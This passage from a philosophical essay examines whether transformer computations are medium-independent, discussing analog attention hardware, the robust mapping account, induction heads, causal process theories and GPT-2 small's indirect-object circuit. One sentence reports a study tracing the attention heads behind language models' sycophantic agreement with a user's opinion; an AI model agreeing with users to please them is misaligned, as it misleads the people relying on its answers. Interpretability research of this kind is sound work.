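Those arrays only multiply by fixed weights, and digital circuits compute the products of queries and keys. Leroux, Manea and colleagues (2024), in *Analog In-Memory Computing Attention Mechanism for Fast and Energy-Efficient Large Language Models*, designed analog circuits for these products too, and tested them in simulation. The circuits store keys and values as charges on leaky capacitors, with only eight distinguishable levels, and the multiplication is not quite linear. They also replace softmax with a simpler function, ReLU, which returns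 zero for negative scores and a proportional value for positive ones up to a maximum, so the attention weights no longer add up to 1.

Leroux and colleagues first fine-tuned GPT-2 small under all these constraints except the non-linear multiplication. When they added that, the model's perplexity, a measure of how uncertain its predictions are, was 1,757. Rescaling the signals in each head reduced it to 21. After more training, the model scored 62.6 per cent on a test of physical common sense, against 62.9 per cent for the original GPT-2, but it was clearly worse at predicting the last word of a passage (27.9 against 32.6 per cent). They estimate that the attention circuits would use up to 90,000 times less energy than a consumer GPU.

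### What has to stay the same

Piccinini holds that whatever is medium-independent is also multiply realizable. For example, any medium that allows short signals, long signals and pauses can carry a message in Morse code. But not everything that is multiply realizable is medium-independent. His example is mousetraps, which can be built in different ways but all have to act on mice.

The analog version of GPT-2 small predicts text about as well as the original on several tests, but it follows different rules. This shows that predicting text is multiply realizable, but not that one computation can run in two media, because for that the rule has to stay the same. The simulated Phi-4 with rotated weights is a better example, since its equations are equivalent to the original ones. In the terms of *From the Transformer to a Formal Semantics of Coordinated Transformations* (Giunti and Garavaglia,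 2026), replacing softmax with ReLU changes the mathematical instantiation of an attention head, whereas moving the same arithmetic from a GPU to an analog array changes only its mechanical realization.

How closely the results have to match is less clear, but the equations plus a tolerance make a better rule than either the exact equations or the equations with every rounding step specified. No hardware follows the exact equations. If the rule includes every rounding step, a GPU starts to perform a different computation when another user's request joins the batch and changes the rounding. Both of these rules are medium-independent, since they can be stated without mentioning silicon, but neither is a good description of what engineers are trying to build. The tolerance has to apply to the vectors inside the model as well as to its answers, because otherwise a chip that uses ReLU could count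 as computing softmax.

Medium independence therefore requires only that the definition of the computation not mention the hardware, which can still affect the results. A medium can implement the computation if it has enough distinguishable states and can keep them distinguishable for long enough. One day after programming, the devices that Karfakis and Gupta simulated have an effective precision of about four bits, or sixteen levels. This was not enough for Phi-4 with the original weights and almost enough with the rotated ones, so the number of levels alone doesn't determine whether a medium is suitable.

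Some parts of a transformer also need more precision than others. In *Attention Under Attack*, Rahman and Qian (2026) found that analog noise does the most harm in the query, key and value projections, while feed-forward layers tolerate it comparatively well. In later layers, noise scattered attention over the wrong tokens and disrupted the routing of information. Queries and keys may be sensitive partly because softmax exaggerates small differences between scores.

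### The robust mapping account

In *The Physical Signature of Computation* (2024), Neal Anderson and Piccinini propose a test for whether a medium really carries a computation. They call it the robust mapping account. It keeps the old idea that a system computes if its physical states map onto computational states, but restricts which mappings count. Kersten (2026), in *Neal Anderson & Gualtiero Piccinini, The Physical Signature of Computation*, a review of the book, lists four criteria:

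- S: the mapping assigns physical states to the inputs, internal states and outputs of the computation, and the system's lawful behaviour generates the steps of the computation.
- P: every step of the computation corresponds to one or more lawful physical changes.
- PCE, or physical-computational equivalence: each physical state carries the same amount of information about the course of the computation as the computational state it maps to.
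- U: an agent could use the system to perform the computation.

A mapping that meets only S and P is weak. One that also meets PCE is robust, and Anderson and Piccinini think a robust mapping is enough for a system to compute. A mapping that meets all four is strong, as in ordinary digital computers.

PCE rules out most of the unwanted mappings. Take an AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. Suppose someone heats a rock to one of four temperatures, one for each pair of inputs, and lets it cool for a while, so that it ends at one of four lower temperatures. She labels one of these "1" and the other three "0", to match the gate. The transitions are lawful and the labels are correct, but you can tell from the final temperature which inputs the rock started with, whereas an output of 0 from an AND gate is compatible with three pairs of inputs. The rock's states carry more information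 than the gate's, so the mapping fails PCE. The person computed AND when she assigned the labels; the rock did not. In a transistor circuit, the output voltage falls in the same low range for all three pairs of inputs that give 0, so nobody has to group them afterwards.

Analog arrays can fail PCE in the opposite direction. A 6-bit converter has only 64 output levels and gives the same reading for every total above its maximum, so its output carries less information than the number in the equations. Such an array doesn't robustly implement the exact equations, but it may robustly implement a coarser computation with 64 levels. On this analysis, the Phi-4 that scored 27.0 per cent might be correctly performing a computation other than the intended one.

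We can say that a system miscomputes only if we know what it is for, and the robust mapping account deliberately leaves this out. Anderson and Piccinini regard it as complementary to the mechanistic account. A system can bear the "physical signature" of a computation whether or not its function is to perform that computation, and the mechanistic account adds the function. But Kersten asks whether the mechanistic account has become obsolete. The robust mapping account does seem to be enough to rule out rocks as computers. However, it can't distinguish a faulty implementation of one function from a good implementation of another, and it doesn't explain how a system gets from its inputs to its outputs. The mechanistic account is still needed for both, and explaining how inputs lead to outputs matters most to people who study transformers.

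### Three objections

Danielle Williams thinks that mappings explain when a physical system implements a particular formal computation, while mechanisms explain what separates systems that compute from those that don't. On her view, leaving details out of a description of a circuit never turns it into a formal computation, because the result still describes a circuit. In her response to the 2024 book, she adds that the book uses mappings for artefacts and mechanisms for brains, though its stated aim is a unified account.

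Anderson and Piccinini reply that the two questions are aspects of the same question. They take no position on whether abstract objects exist outside space and time, and only compare physical systems with mathematical definitions. If we leave out a system's materials, components and forces, and what remains fits the definition of a computation, the physical and mathematical descriptions coincide. This seems sufficient for a transformer's equations, because engineers can compare an array's output with the product they wanted it to compute. It is less convincing for what an attention head has learned, because leaving out the physical details does not settle which of several possible rules the head follows.

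Marcin Miłkowski doubts that medium independence is distinctive of computation. By his count, two hydrogen molecules and one oxygen molecule have 18 degrees of freedom in total, as do the two water molecules they form. He argues that the way energy spreads over these degrees of freedom fully explains the explosive reaction, although no one considers the reaction a computation. If degrees of freedom can explain chemistry, then a definition in terms of them does not distinguish computation from anything else. He also finds the distinction between "structural" terms, such as degrees of freedom, and "constitutive" terms, such as materials, too unclear to rely on.

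Anderson and Piccinini answer that they claim medium independence for computations, which are methods of solving mathematical problems, and not for chemical reactions. This mostly restates the distinction that Miłkowski questions. A better answer would be to test whether a process still produces the same result in a different medium. A circuit with 18 suitable variables could reproduce the pattern by which the energy spreads, but it would not heat a room, whereas a circuit that reproduces the pattern by which Phi-4 selects its next token selects the same token. This test doesn't require a sharp line between structural and constitutive terms, although the blurred line remains a problem for any definition that relies on it.

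Mazviita Chirimuuta's objection concerns brains. She argues that a medium-independent system needs a sharp line between the properties that carry the code and all the others, and that maintaining this line takes energy. Engineers, for example, have to hold voltages within two ranges and run fans so that heat doesn't disturb them. Brains could not spare that energy, so they probably evolved to use whatever properties nerve cells happened to have. She compares two ways of sending messages with a flock of sheep on a hillside. One is to confine the sheep to paths between electric fences, in which case anything else that can stand on a path would work as well. The other is to let them roam and gradually learn to read their movements. This would take less energy and convey more, but replacing the sheep with goats would ruin the code.

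Anderson and Piccinini reply that a computation can be medium-independent even though every implementation of it depends on its medium. Medium independence means only that something else could implement the same computation, so it is not a design strategy that could be wasteful or efficient. Whether a medium could implement the computation depends on its structure and capacities, not on how it evolved.

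Analog chips offer some support to both sides. Leroux and colleagues got their energy savings by using the physics of transistors and capacitors to do the multiplication. As Chirimuuta would expect, a model trained for other hardware then failed until they adapted it. But the adapted model's rule consists of polynomials, a decay factor and rounding to a few levels, all of which can be specified without referring to capacitors. Its benchmark scores come from software that simulates the circuits, so the same computation can also run on other hardware. Chirimuuta could answer that the engineers knew which properties of their circuits to include, whereas neuroscientists can't be sure that the details they leave out of a model of the brain are irrelevant. This is a good reason to be cautious about brains, but not to doubt that transformers are medium-independent.

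### Drayson's dilemma

Zoe Drayson agrees that computation is medium-independent, and has defended the idea in print, but she doubts that it fits the mechanistic account. On that account, the vehicles of a computation are parts of a concrete mechanism. Yet vehicles seem to be medium-independent only when described abstractly. Abstract vehicles can't be parts of a mechanism, because those parts have to be physical, while concrete vehicles are particular things such as voltages or conductances, and so can't be medium-independent. Drayson also shares the worry, which Fuentes tried to answer, that a description without physical detail is only a sketch of a mechanism. Piccinini himself, with Craver, once distinguished such sketches from full explanations.

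Piccinini answers that an "abstract" vehicle is a concrete aspect of its implementation, one that different implementations of the same computation share. In his 2020 book, an aspect is part of a property. For example, a wire at 0.9 volts and a full water tank can each be in the upper of two distinguishable states. Being in the upper state is as much a fact about the wire as its exact voltage is, and it can cause the next gate to switch. Piccinini accepts that vehicles are concrete but denies that this makes them medium-dependent. He refers to Fuentes's higher-order mechanisms for a fuller version of the idea.

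The Feynman experiment suggests how the aspects that runs share can explain their output. All 1,000 runs used the same weights and prompt, and approximately the same vectors. These shared aspects completely explain why the texts agreed for 102 tokens, so adding the order of every addition would not improve the explanation. But explaining why eight runs then continued differently from the rest requires that order, and a description without it is only a sketch of the divergence.

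### Where a head is

Piccinini's answer is easiest to accept when the vehicle is the state of one wire. An attention head is a harder case because it has no fixed place on a GPU. According to Thinking Machines Lab, the usual programs for attention divide the work among cores by request, by head and by query position. If this leaves cores idle, the programs also divide the earlier positions that the head reads from, so four cores might handle 250 positions each. One head's work may therefore run on one core or several, and the same cores may compute another head or a feed-forward layer a moment later.

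Analog designs differ in how they assign hardware to attention heads. Leroux and colleagues give each head its own area of half a square millimetre, with sixteen pairs of small arrays. In the ALBERT chip, all twelve layers share one set of weights, so the devices that hold a head's weights serve every layer in turn. The design that Karfakis and Gupta simulate splits each head's work between the arrays that hold its weights and the digital circuits that compare queries with keys.

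The internal states of a head can differ as well as its location. In place of a head's output-value matrices W_V and W_O, Karfakis and Gupta store R W_V and W_O Rᵀ. Since Rᵀ R cancels out,

(W_O Rᵀ) (R W_V) h_j = W_O W_V h_j

The head's output is the same as before, but the compressed vector between the two matrices now consists of different numbers. The aspect that the two implementations share is a pattern in the whole vector, such as its length and the angles it makes with other such vectors, rather than any single number. Piccinini's answer can accommodate this only if an aspect can be a relation among many physical states.

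What the head writes is even harder to find in the hardware. The standard method joins the compressed outputs of all the heads in a layer end to end and multiplies the result by one large matrix. This gives the sum of what all the heads write, but no subtotal for each head. The arrays in Karfakis and Gupta's simulations have 512 rows. If such an array ran GPT-2 small, whose heads output 64 numbers each, the currents from eight heads would merge on every wire before a converter measured them. On a GPU, each product of a weight and an input exists for an instant, but the GPU may add the products in an order that never gives a subtotal for one head. Similarly, a computer that starts by adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ never computes the sum of the two large numbers.

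Researchers can still work out what a head contributed by removing it and comparing the totals. By itself, this comparison establishes only difference-making in Hall's sense, not production. The case for production is stronger on the analog array, where the current through the head's own 64 devices physically joins the current on the wire, even though nothing measures it separately.

Not everything that people call a part is a region of space, though the neurons in Machamer and colleagues' example are. In a small office, two employees might do the payroll on Monday and the invoices on Tuesday, and divide the work differently each week. Payroll is still a distinct part of what the office does. It draws on certain records, certain payments depend on it, and it can go wrong while the invoices are fine. A sceptic who concluded that heads are parts of the equations and not of any machine would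 be right if a part had to be a region of space.

A head can be a part of a running transformer in this sense. In a given run, it is whatever physical activity takes certain vectors, applies certain weights to them and passes the result to later operations. Only the weights persist between runs, and even they can move to another memory address. Giunti and Garavaglia similarly treat heads as a type of subsystem identified by its local functional organization, whatever the surrounding architecture.

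If parts are defined this way, researchers can't find a head by looking at a chip, so they need interventions that have a counterpart on each kind of hardware. To remove a head on a GPU, they can overwrite its output-value weights with zeros. On an analog array, they can set the corresponding conductances so that the currents cancel. If both machines then stop completing "Paris is the capital of" with "France", the head was part of both mechanisms, even though it may have occupied its own half square millimetre of the analog array and had no fixed place on the GPU. If only one machine stops, the explanation has to mention something about that machine's hardware.

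## The induction head and the copying of tokens

The head that copies city names was an invented example, but researchers have found many real heads that copy tokens. The best known are induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. If B followed A earlier in a text and A occurs again, an induction head raises the score of B. It relies on another head in an earlier layer, which marks each position with the token before it. The induction head attends to the position whose mark matches the current token and copies the token at that position.

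### A worked example

In a text of four tokens (a start marker, "Anna", "Berg" and "Anna" again), the pattern suggests that "Berg" comes next. Suppose the residual stream has only six numbers at each position, in three pairs. The first pair represents the token itself, with (1, 0) for "Anna", (0, 1) for "Berg" and (0, 0) for the start marker. The second pair represents the previous token. The third contains the scores for "Anna" and "Berg" as the next token.

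| Position | Token | At the start | After the earlier head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start marker | (0, 0), (0, 0), (0, 0) | (0, 0), (0, 0), (0, 0) |
| 2 | Anna | (1, 0), (0, 0), (0, 0) | (1, 0), (0, 0), (0, 0) |
| 3 | Berg | (0, 1), (0, 0), (0, 0) | (0, 1), (1, 0), (0, 0) |
| 4 | Anna | (1, 0), (0, 0), (0, 0) | (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, 0) |

At each position, the earlier head, a "previous-token head", attends only to the position just before. It adds the first pair from that position to the second pair at the current one. Position 3 now has the mark (1, 0), because "Anna" came before "Berg".

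At position 4, the induction head makes its query from the first pair, (1, 0), and its keys from the second pairs of all four positions. The dot product is 1 at position 3 and 0 everywhere else. If the head's weights multiply these scores by 5, softmax gives position 3 an attention weight of 0.98 and the other positions less than 0.01 each. The output-value weights then take the first pair from each position, multiply it by 5 and add it, in proportion to the attention weights, to the third pair at position 4:

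5 × [0.98 × (0, 1) + 0.007 × (1, 0) + 0.007 × (1, 0)] ≈ (0.07, 4.9)

The two small terms come from the two occurrences of "Anna". If these names were the only possible tokens, the model would now give "Berg" a probability of about 99 per cent. None of the weights is specific to this order of names, so the same two heads would continue "Berg Anna Berg" with "Anna".

In real transformers, tokens and marks are directions in a space of hundreds of dimensions, not the separate pairs of numbers used in this example. When there is no match, the head in this example would spread its attention evenly and write a mixture, whereas trained induction heads tend to attend to the start marker and write almost nothing.

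### The discovery and the smeared key

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) discovered induction heads in tiny transformers without feed-forward layers. In a model with one layer, 10 of the 12 heads did a significant amount of copying, but crudely. They attended to earlier tokens that often follow the current one in ordinary text, regardless of what had followed it in this text. In a model with two layers, several second-layer heads used information that a single first-layer head had written. These heads could continue even a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, which the statistics of ordinary text don't help predict.

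In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) looked for induction heads in 34 models of very different sizes. They count a head as an induction head if, on a repeated sequence of random tokens, it attends to the token that followed the current one at its previous occurrence (prefix matching) and raises that token's score (copying).

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" suggests that induction heads may account for most in-context learning, meaning the improvement in a model's predictions as it gets further into a text. The paper measures this improvement as the difference in prediction error between the 50th and 500th tokens. Early in training, when the models had seen between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, the difference grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. At 0.4, the model typically gives the right token about one and a half times as much probability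 at the later position. Induction heads formed in the same period. One-layer models developed neither the heads nor much in-context learning.

Two changes that happen together can have a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture. They let each head learn a number s between 0 and 1 that "smears" the key of each position with the key of the position before it:

key_j ← s · key_j + (1 − s) · key_{j−1}

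This replaces the previous-token head, so an induction head should need only one layer. As they predicted, one-layer models now acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier than before. They also deleted heads from small trained models and found that, in those without feed-forward layers, almost all in-context learning came from the induction heads. They did not delete heads from their largest models, and described the evidence there as mainly correlational.

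They define an induction head by what it has to do and leave open how it does it. In GPT-2 they saw signs of a second method, in which the earlier head copies the position of the previous "Anna" and the later head attends one position later. Continuing a repeated sequence is therefore multiply realizable, even among transformers.

### What later studies changed

Later work on small models made the account more exact. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that only three dimensions of weight space account for the emergence of an induction head, and that the time it takes to emerge grows with the square of the context length. In *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026), a model learns to match and copy vectors instead of words. Its heads had no clear roles at training step 120, but by step 200 the first-layer heads were previous-token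 heads, the second-layer heads were induction heads, and the error had dropped. One-layer models failed at the task.

The account of larger models has changed more. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found that these models copy both single tokens and whole words. They gave models a list of random tokens followed by a word of several tokens, such as "waxwing", which may be split into "w", "ax" and "wing". Then they repeated the list. They took one head's output at the end of the repeated list and patched it into a run in which the first half was different. In that run they supplied the "w" and measured whether "ax" became more probable. If it did, the head probably carried the whole word and not just its first token. They call such heads concept induction heads, and those that copy one token at a time token induction heads. Token heads attend to the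 next token to copy, while concept heads attend to the last token of the next word, where models usually gather information about the whole word.

Concept heads and token heads have different functions. In Llama-2-7b, disabling the concept heads impaired translation and the choice of synonyms and antonyms, but not literal copying. Disabling the token heads left the model unable to copy nonsense, but it could still copy English words and translate them. When Feucht and colleagues disabled 32 token heads and prompted the model to repeat a sentence, it paraphrased the sentence. In the same test, Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop in a more compact form. The results of disabling token heads were less clear in another model, Pythia-6.9b.

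Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, questioned how much induction heads contribute to in-context learning. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output represents a task, such as giving the opposite of a word. Adding this output to a run that contains no useful examples often makes the model perform the task. Yin and Steinhardt tested 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters on prompts with ten solved examples and a new problem. Disabling function-vector heads while sparing the strongest induction heads greatly reduced accuracy. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction heads while sparing the strongest function-vector heads reduced accuracy about as little as disabling random heads did.

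This is compatible with the earlier measurements, because "in-context learning" had meant both predicting late tokens better than early ones and learning a task from examples. Olsson and colleagues measured the first by comparing the 50th and 500th tokens. On that comparison, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in all but the smallest models, though less so as models grew. Many function-vector heads started out as induction heads. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around training step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000.

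Induction heads are still essential in fairly small models when a task requires copying tokens. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that disabling all induction heads reduced the performance of models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on artificial sequences. A 3-billion-parameter model got much worse but stayed above chance. Disabling the same number of other heads had little effect.

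### Matrix operations as causes

*Making sense of transformer success* (2025), an article in *Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that an induction head is a mechanism in the sense of Machamer, Darden and Craver. Its entities are layers, embedded tokens, matrices and the query, key and value vectors. The causal relations among them are matrix operations on the vectors, and together these operations produce the phenomenon, the prediction of the next token. The article also places the induction head in a hierarchy of mechanisms. Lower-level mechanisms produce copying and prefix matching, which interact to produce the induction head, which in turn contributes to in-context learning.

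The match with the definition is close, especially if the mechanism is the pair of heads and not just the later one. But a matrix operation, as mathematics, doesn't cause anything, since five times 0.98 is 4.9 whether or not any machine calculates it. The causes and effects occur in a machine carrying out the multiplication, where a state standing for 0.98 leads to one standing for 4.9. The article can make this correction without giving up medium independence because Piccinini takes vehicles to be aspects of concrete states.

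A second difficulty is that all heads perform the same matrix operations, including heads that copy nothing. If these operations were the only activities, the explanation would not distinguish an induction head from any other head. Matching and copying are better candidates for the activities of this mechanism. The matrix operations would then be the lower-level steps by which the heads match and copy, just as chemical reactions are the steps by which a cell carries out transcription.

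The hierarchy is less well supported at its upper end, where it links induction to in-context learning. For this link, the article relies on Olsson and colleagues, whose causal evidence comes mostly from small models. Barez and colleagues consider the two heads sufficient for induction in the two-layer model, but note that the mechanism is more complex in larger models. Yin and Steinhardt's experiments give reason not to assume that the same pair of heads explains how a large model learns a task from examples.

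### The marks of an activity

Machamer and colleagues list features by which scientists tell one activity from another, though they offer no general test for activities. These features include an activity's location, duration and rate, the kinds of entities that take part, how much energy it needs and how far it reaches. An activity must also bring about a change, and it depends on set-up conditions.

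Copying brings about a change. In the worked example, "Anna" and "Berg" both score 0 at position 4 before the induction head acts, and "Berg" leads by 4.8 afterwards. Elhage and colleagues point out that what the head adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later component removes it, so the change is also available to every later layer.

Copying has a location within the model, namely a particular head, a source position and a destination position, although that head may have no fixed place on a chip. It doesn't depend on speed the way chemical transmission between neurons does. Transmission fails if the molecules diffuse too slowly, but a slow chip copies "Berg" just as well as a fast one. The order of the steps does matter, because the previous-token head must write its mark before the induction head forms its keys, which is why an ordinary transformer needs two layers for this.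 The amount that the head writes, which depends on the attention weight and the output-value weights, corresponds to a rate. Copying therefore has the temporal organization that Machamer and colleagues look for, but it is measured in steps and quantities instead of seconds, as a medium-independent activity almost has to be.

Copying can also fail. If the previous-token head is deleted, the induction head has no marks to match. If "Anna" occurred twice before, followed once by "Berg" and once by "Holm", the induction head divides its attention and makes both names more likely. Even successful copying can lead to a wrong prediction. When Olsson and colleagues tested models on the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, predictions of the first "Mrs Potter" got worse once induction heads had formed, because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs" in the paragraph and the models now predicted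 it again.

Whether any of this counts as a malfunction depends on what the heads are for. There is good evidence that training produces induction heads because they copy. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes models with a separate component that does this kind of copying. These models copied random sequences better than ordinary models, but on one test they had only 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in the ordinary models. If induction heads developed for some other reason, giving the model another way to copy should not make them rarer.

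One training method resembles natural selection in a way that gradient descent usually doesn't, because it makes new heads from old ones. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), some models grow deeper during training as their existing layers are duplicated. Most of the strongest induction heads in the finished model began as duplicates of early induction heads and developed further during training. The resemblance is limited because the method duplicates whole layers rather than selecting the useful heads in them.

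### Whether "copying" is the right word

Three facts seem to count against calling this copying an activity. The source doesn't change, nothing has to leave it (unless information counts as a thing that can travel), and the head writes a transformed vector rather than the token itself. In the example, the first pair at position 3 is (0, 1), which identifies the token there. The head writes roughly (0, 4.9) to the third pair at position 4, where it affects which token comes next.

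Transcription in a cell has all three features. The DNA survives, none of it ends up in the new molecule, and that molecule is RNA, with a sequence complementary to that of the strand the cell reads. Biologists still treat transcription as a productive activity, because the order of the bases in the DNA determines the order in the RNA through a series of chemical steps. Likewise, the vector at position 3 determines what the transformer's head adds at position 4 through a series of multiplications and additions. So copying can have these features and still be an activity, but they do mean that the head doesn't carry a token from one place to another.

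They also make it harder to say which heads copy. Elhage and colleagues multiply together all the matrices between the attended token and the final scores. A head copies perfectly if the resulting matrix raises the score of each token whenever the head attends to it. In the worked example, the matrix has 5 in both places on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. The matrix for a real vocabulary has billions of entries, so Elhage and colleagues summarize it by its eigenvalues. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a vector whose direction it leaves unchanged. Positive eigenvalues suggest that sets of tokens raise their own scores.

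They warn that this does not prove copying. Suppose that attending to "Anna" changes the scores of "Anna" and "Berg" by −1 and −2, and attending to "Berg" changes them by 5 and 6. The matrix of these changes has eigenvalues 1 and 4, both positive, yet attending to "Anna" lowers the score of "Anna".

Attention patterns are an even less reliable guide. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which traces heads back to the training examples that shaped them, found that a measure based only on prefix matching was worse at identifying the examples that promote induction than one that included the output-value weights. This is one reason to look at both halves of a head. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found that only 7 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct both match prefixes and copy by its thresholds. None of the ten heads most responsible for agreeing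 with a user's opinion was among those seven.

### Marks and conserved quantities

Some philosophers have tried to explain what connects a cause to its effect. Wesley Salmon proposed in 1984 that causal processes are those that can transmit a mark. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Processes*, a mark is a change in some characteristic of a process, introduced by a single local interaction. The process transmits the mark if the change persists at every later stage without further interactions, as a scratch on a moving car does. A moving shadow is only a pseudo-process, because a local change to it normally disappears as the shadow moves on.

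Copying fits the basic idea well. Doubling the first pair at position 3 to (0, 2) after the previous-token head has acted raises the score of "Berg" at position 4 from 4.9 to 9.8. Changing a number in a saved log of the same run would have no effect on the prediction.

On a strict reading, however, copying fails two of Salmon's conditions. His principle excludes further interactions, but a chip has to read, multiply and rewrite the numbers many times between the source and the result. This may be a fault in the principle, since it also excludes sound waves and electric currents. The second failure is more awkward. Salmon requires both processes to change when they interact, but copying changes only the destination. Reading a memory cell may briefly disturb its charge, but that disturbance is not what makes the event copying.

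Froeyman argues in *The Ontology of Causal Process Theories* that the mark theory is really a counterfactual theory. If so, the doubling experiment shows that changing the source would have changed the result, which is difference-making. It would not give us a separate account of production.

Phil Dowe's theory replaces marks with conserved quantities, such as energy, momentum and electric charge. A causal process is the path through space and time of an object that has such a quantity, and a causal interaction occurs where two such paths meet and the objects exchange a conserved quantity. The parts of a running chip constantly exchange charge and energy, so every act of copying involves causal interactions in Dowe's sense, but so does a head that copies the wrong name or writes noise. James Woodward made the same objection with an example from billiards. Chalking the white ball is a causal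 interaction, and unbroken processes link it to the black ball's fall into the pocket, yet the chalk doesn't cause the fall.

Dowe's theory has a particular problem with vectors, because it would make a vector's progress through the model a pseudo-process. In reply to a counterexample about a shadow moving across an electrically charged plate, Dowe said that the plate has the charge and the shadow merely moves. By the same reasoning, the charge belongs to the memory cells and not to the vector. The same would be true of any medium-independent vehicle, because such a vehicle is defined without reference to charge, energy or momentum. A theory that defines production by these quantities can show that a particular chip produces its later states, but it can't single out copying as what produces them. Machamer and colleagues made a similar complaint about applying Salmon's analysis to biology.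 They accept that it may be adequate for some interactions in fundamental physics, but think that it leaves out much of what biologists know about how activities produce change.

### Activities, lower-level mechanisms and interventions

Machamer and Jim Bogen instead give up on a general theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on mechanisms, they replace the general notion of a cause with specific productive activities and leave scientists to identify these. Copying can then be an activity, but this alone gives a sceptic little reason to agree that it is one, since researchers can keep using a verb just because it is convenient.

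The entry also mentions Johannes Persson's objection that activities can't account for effects that many causes produce together. The score of "Berg" might be such an effect. If another head lowers it by 1, the total is 3.9, which neither head produces alone. This is easy to handle in the residual stream, because the score is the sum of the two contributions, +4.9 and −1. It is harder when a feed-forward layer transforms the combined vector and the contributions no longer simply add up.

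Stuart Glennan offers a more informative standard, on which a causal claim at one level is true because of a mechanism at a lower level, except in fundamental physics, where there are no lower mechanisms. Copying meets this standard because the head copies a token by comparing queries with keys, weighting the value vectors and adding the result, and the chip's operations carry out these steps. Critics object that the account is circular, because a mechanism already contains causes. That is a serious problem for a definition of causation, but a less serious one for someone who accepts that chips have causal parts and only wants to know whether copying is real in the same way.

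Woodward would ask whether intervening on one thing changes another. *Making sense of transformer success* treats the smeared key as such an intervention. But smearing gives every head access to the keys of the preceding token, so it could also help other mechanisms that combine neighbouring tokens. The experiment shows that this access matters for in-context learning, but deleting induction heads provides better evidence that those heads are responsible. Woodward also expects that one can change one part of a mechanism without changing how the others work. This holds in a trained model, where overwriting one head's weights leaves all the other weights unchanged, but it may not hold during training. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* found that some heads became stronger as others weakened in a model with 160 million parameters.

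Interventions show that a part matters, but they can't by themselves show that it copies. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) tested eight small models by deleting the strongest induction head and, separately, the feed-forward layer at the same depth. In the smallest model, deleting the head reduced the copying score by 1.41, and deleting the feed-forward layer reduced it by 2.16. Feed-forward layers work on each position separately, so this layer can't have copied anything from an earlier position, despite its larger effect. It may have prepared the vectors that the heads use or processed what they wrote.

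The worked example contains the same distinction on a smaller scale. The score of "Berg" depends on the low match at position 2, since if that match had also been 5, position 3 would have received only about half the attention. But the term that raises "Berg" comes entirely from the vector at position 3, through the output-value weights. We can trace this term step by step, and physical operations compute the sum that includes it even when the chip never stores the term separately. This is a good reason to count copying as production on Glennan's standard, and not only as difference-making. Copying doesn't count as production on Salmon's or Dowe's theories as stated, but those theories have trouble with any activity that can be defined without naming a medium.

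The verdict applies only to heads whose output favours the tokens they attend to. Olsson and colleagues found a head in a large model that works across English, French and German, attending to the counterpart in another language of the word that should come next. It scores 0.85 for prefix matching but only 0.20 for copying, and they suspect that later layers have to process its output further. The head probably contributes to translation, but "copy" does not describe well what it does.

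## The indirect-object circuit and the routing of information

Copying is only useful if a head reads from the right place. An induction head finds the place by matching a mark, but in other circuits some heads do little except direct the attention of later heads. The best-known example is the circuit GPT-2 small uses to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) described it in *Interpretability in the Wild*, which was then, to their knowledge, the largest attempt to explain a natural behaviour of a language model from end to end. GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards, so the circuit now matters mainly as a historical test case, but researchers have tested it unusually thoroughly.

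### Twenty-six heads

In the example, "Mary" is the indirect object and "John" is the subject. "John" occurs twice, so the right answer is "Mary", the name that occurs once. Wang and colleagues generated 100,000 sentences of this kind with random names, places and objects. GPT-2 small scored the indirect object above the subject in 99.3 per cent of them, and the average difference was 3.56 points.

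They traced this behaviour back from the output with a method they call path patching. Path patching changes a head's output only for chosen receivers, such as the final scores or the queries of one later head, and holds the other heads' outputs at their original values. Ordinary patching changes it for every later component. Path patching therefore separates a head's direct effect from its effects through other heads. The replacement activations came from sentences with three different names, none of them repeated.

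The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven classes.

| Class | Heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Mark the word after the first "John" as following "John" |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and write its position |
| Induction heads | 4 | At the second "John", attend to the word after the first and write a similar signal |
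| S-inhibition heads | 4 | At the last word, attend to the second "John" and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | At the last word, attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name movers | 2 | At the last word, attend to "Mary" and lower its score |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Take over if the name movers are missing |

The name movers copy in the same sense as induction heads do. Wang and colleagues calculated what each name mover would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, against less than 20 per cent for an average head. The induction heads in this circuit are unusual because their output helps to locate the first "John" instead of raising the score of the word that followed it.

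The S-inhibition heads ("S" is for subject) do the steering. They write to the last position, where the name movers form their queries, and they send two signals. The token signal identifies the repeated name, and the position signal identifies where it first occurred. To separate these signals, Wang and colleagues patched in the steering heads' outputs from altered sentences. When the two names swapped places in the first clause, the token signal stayed correct but the position signal was wrong, and the average lead of 3.55 points for "Mary" became a deficit of 0.99. When the altered sentences used random names in the original positions, only the position signal was still correct, and the lead fell to 2.45. A simple sum fits all six combinations they tried fairly well:

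lead of "Mary" ≈ 2.31 × S_pos + 0.99 × S_tok

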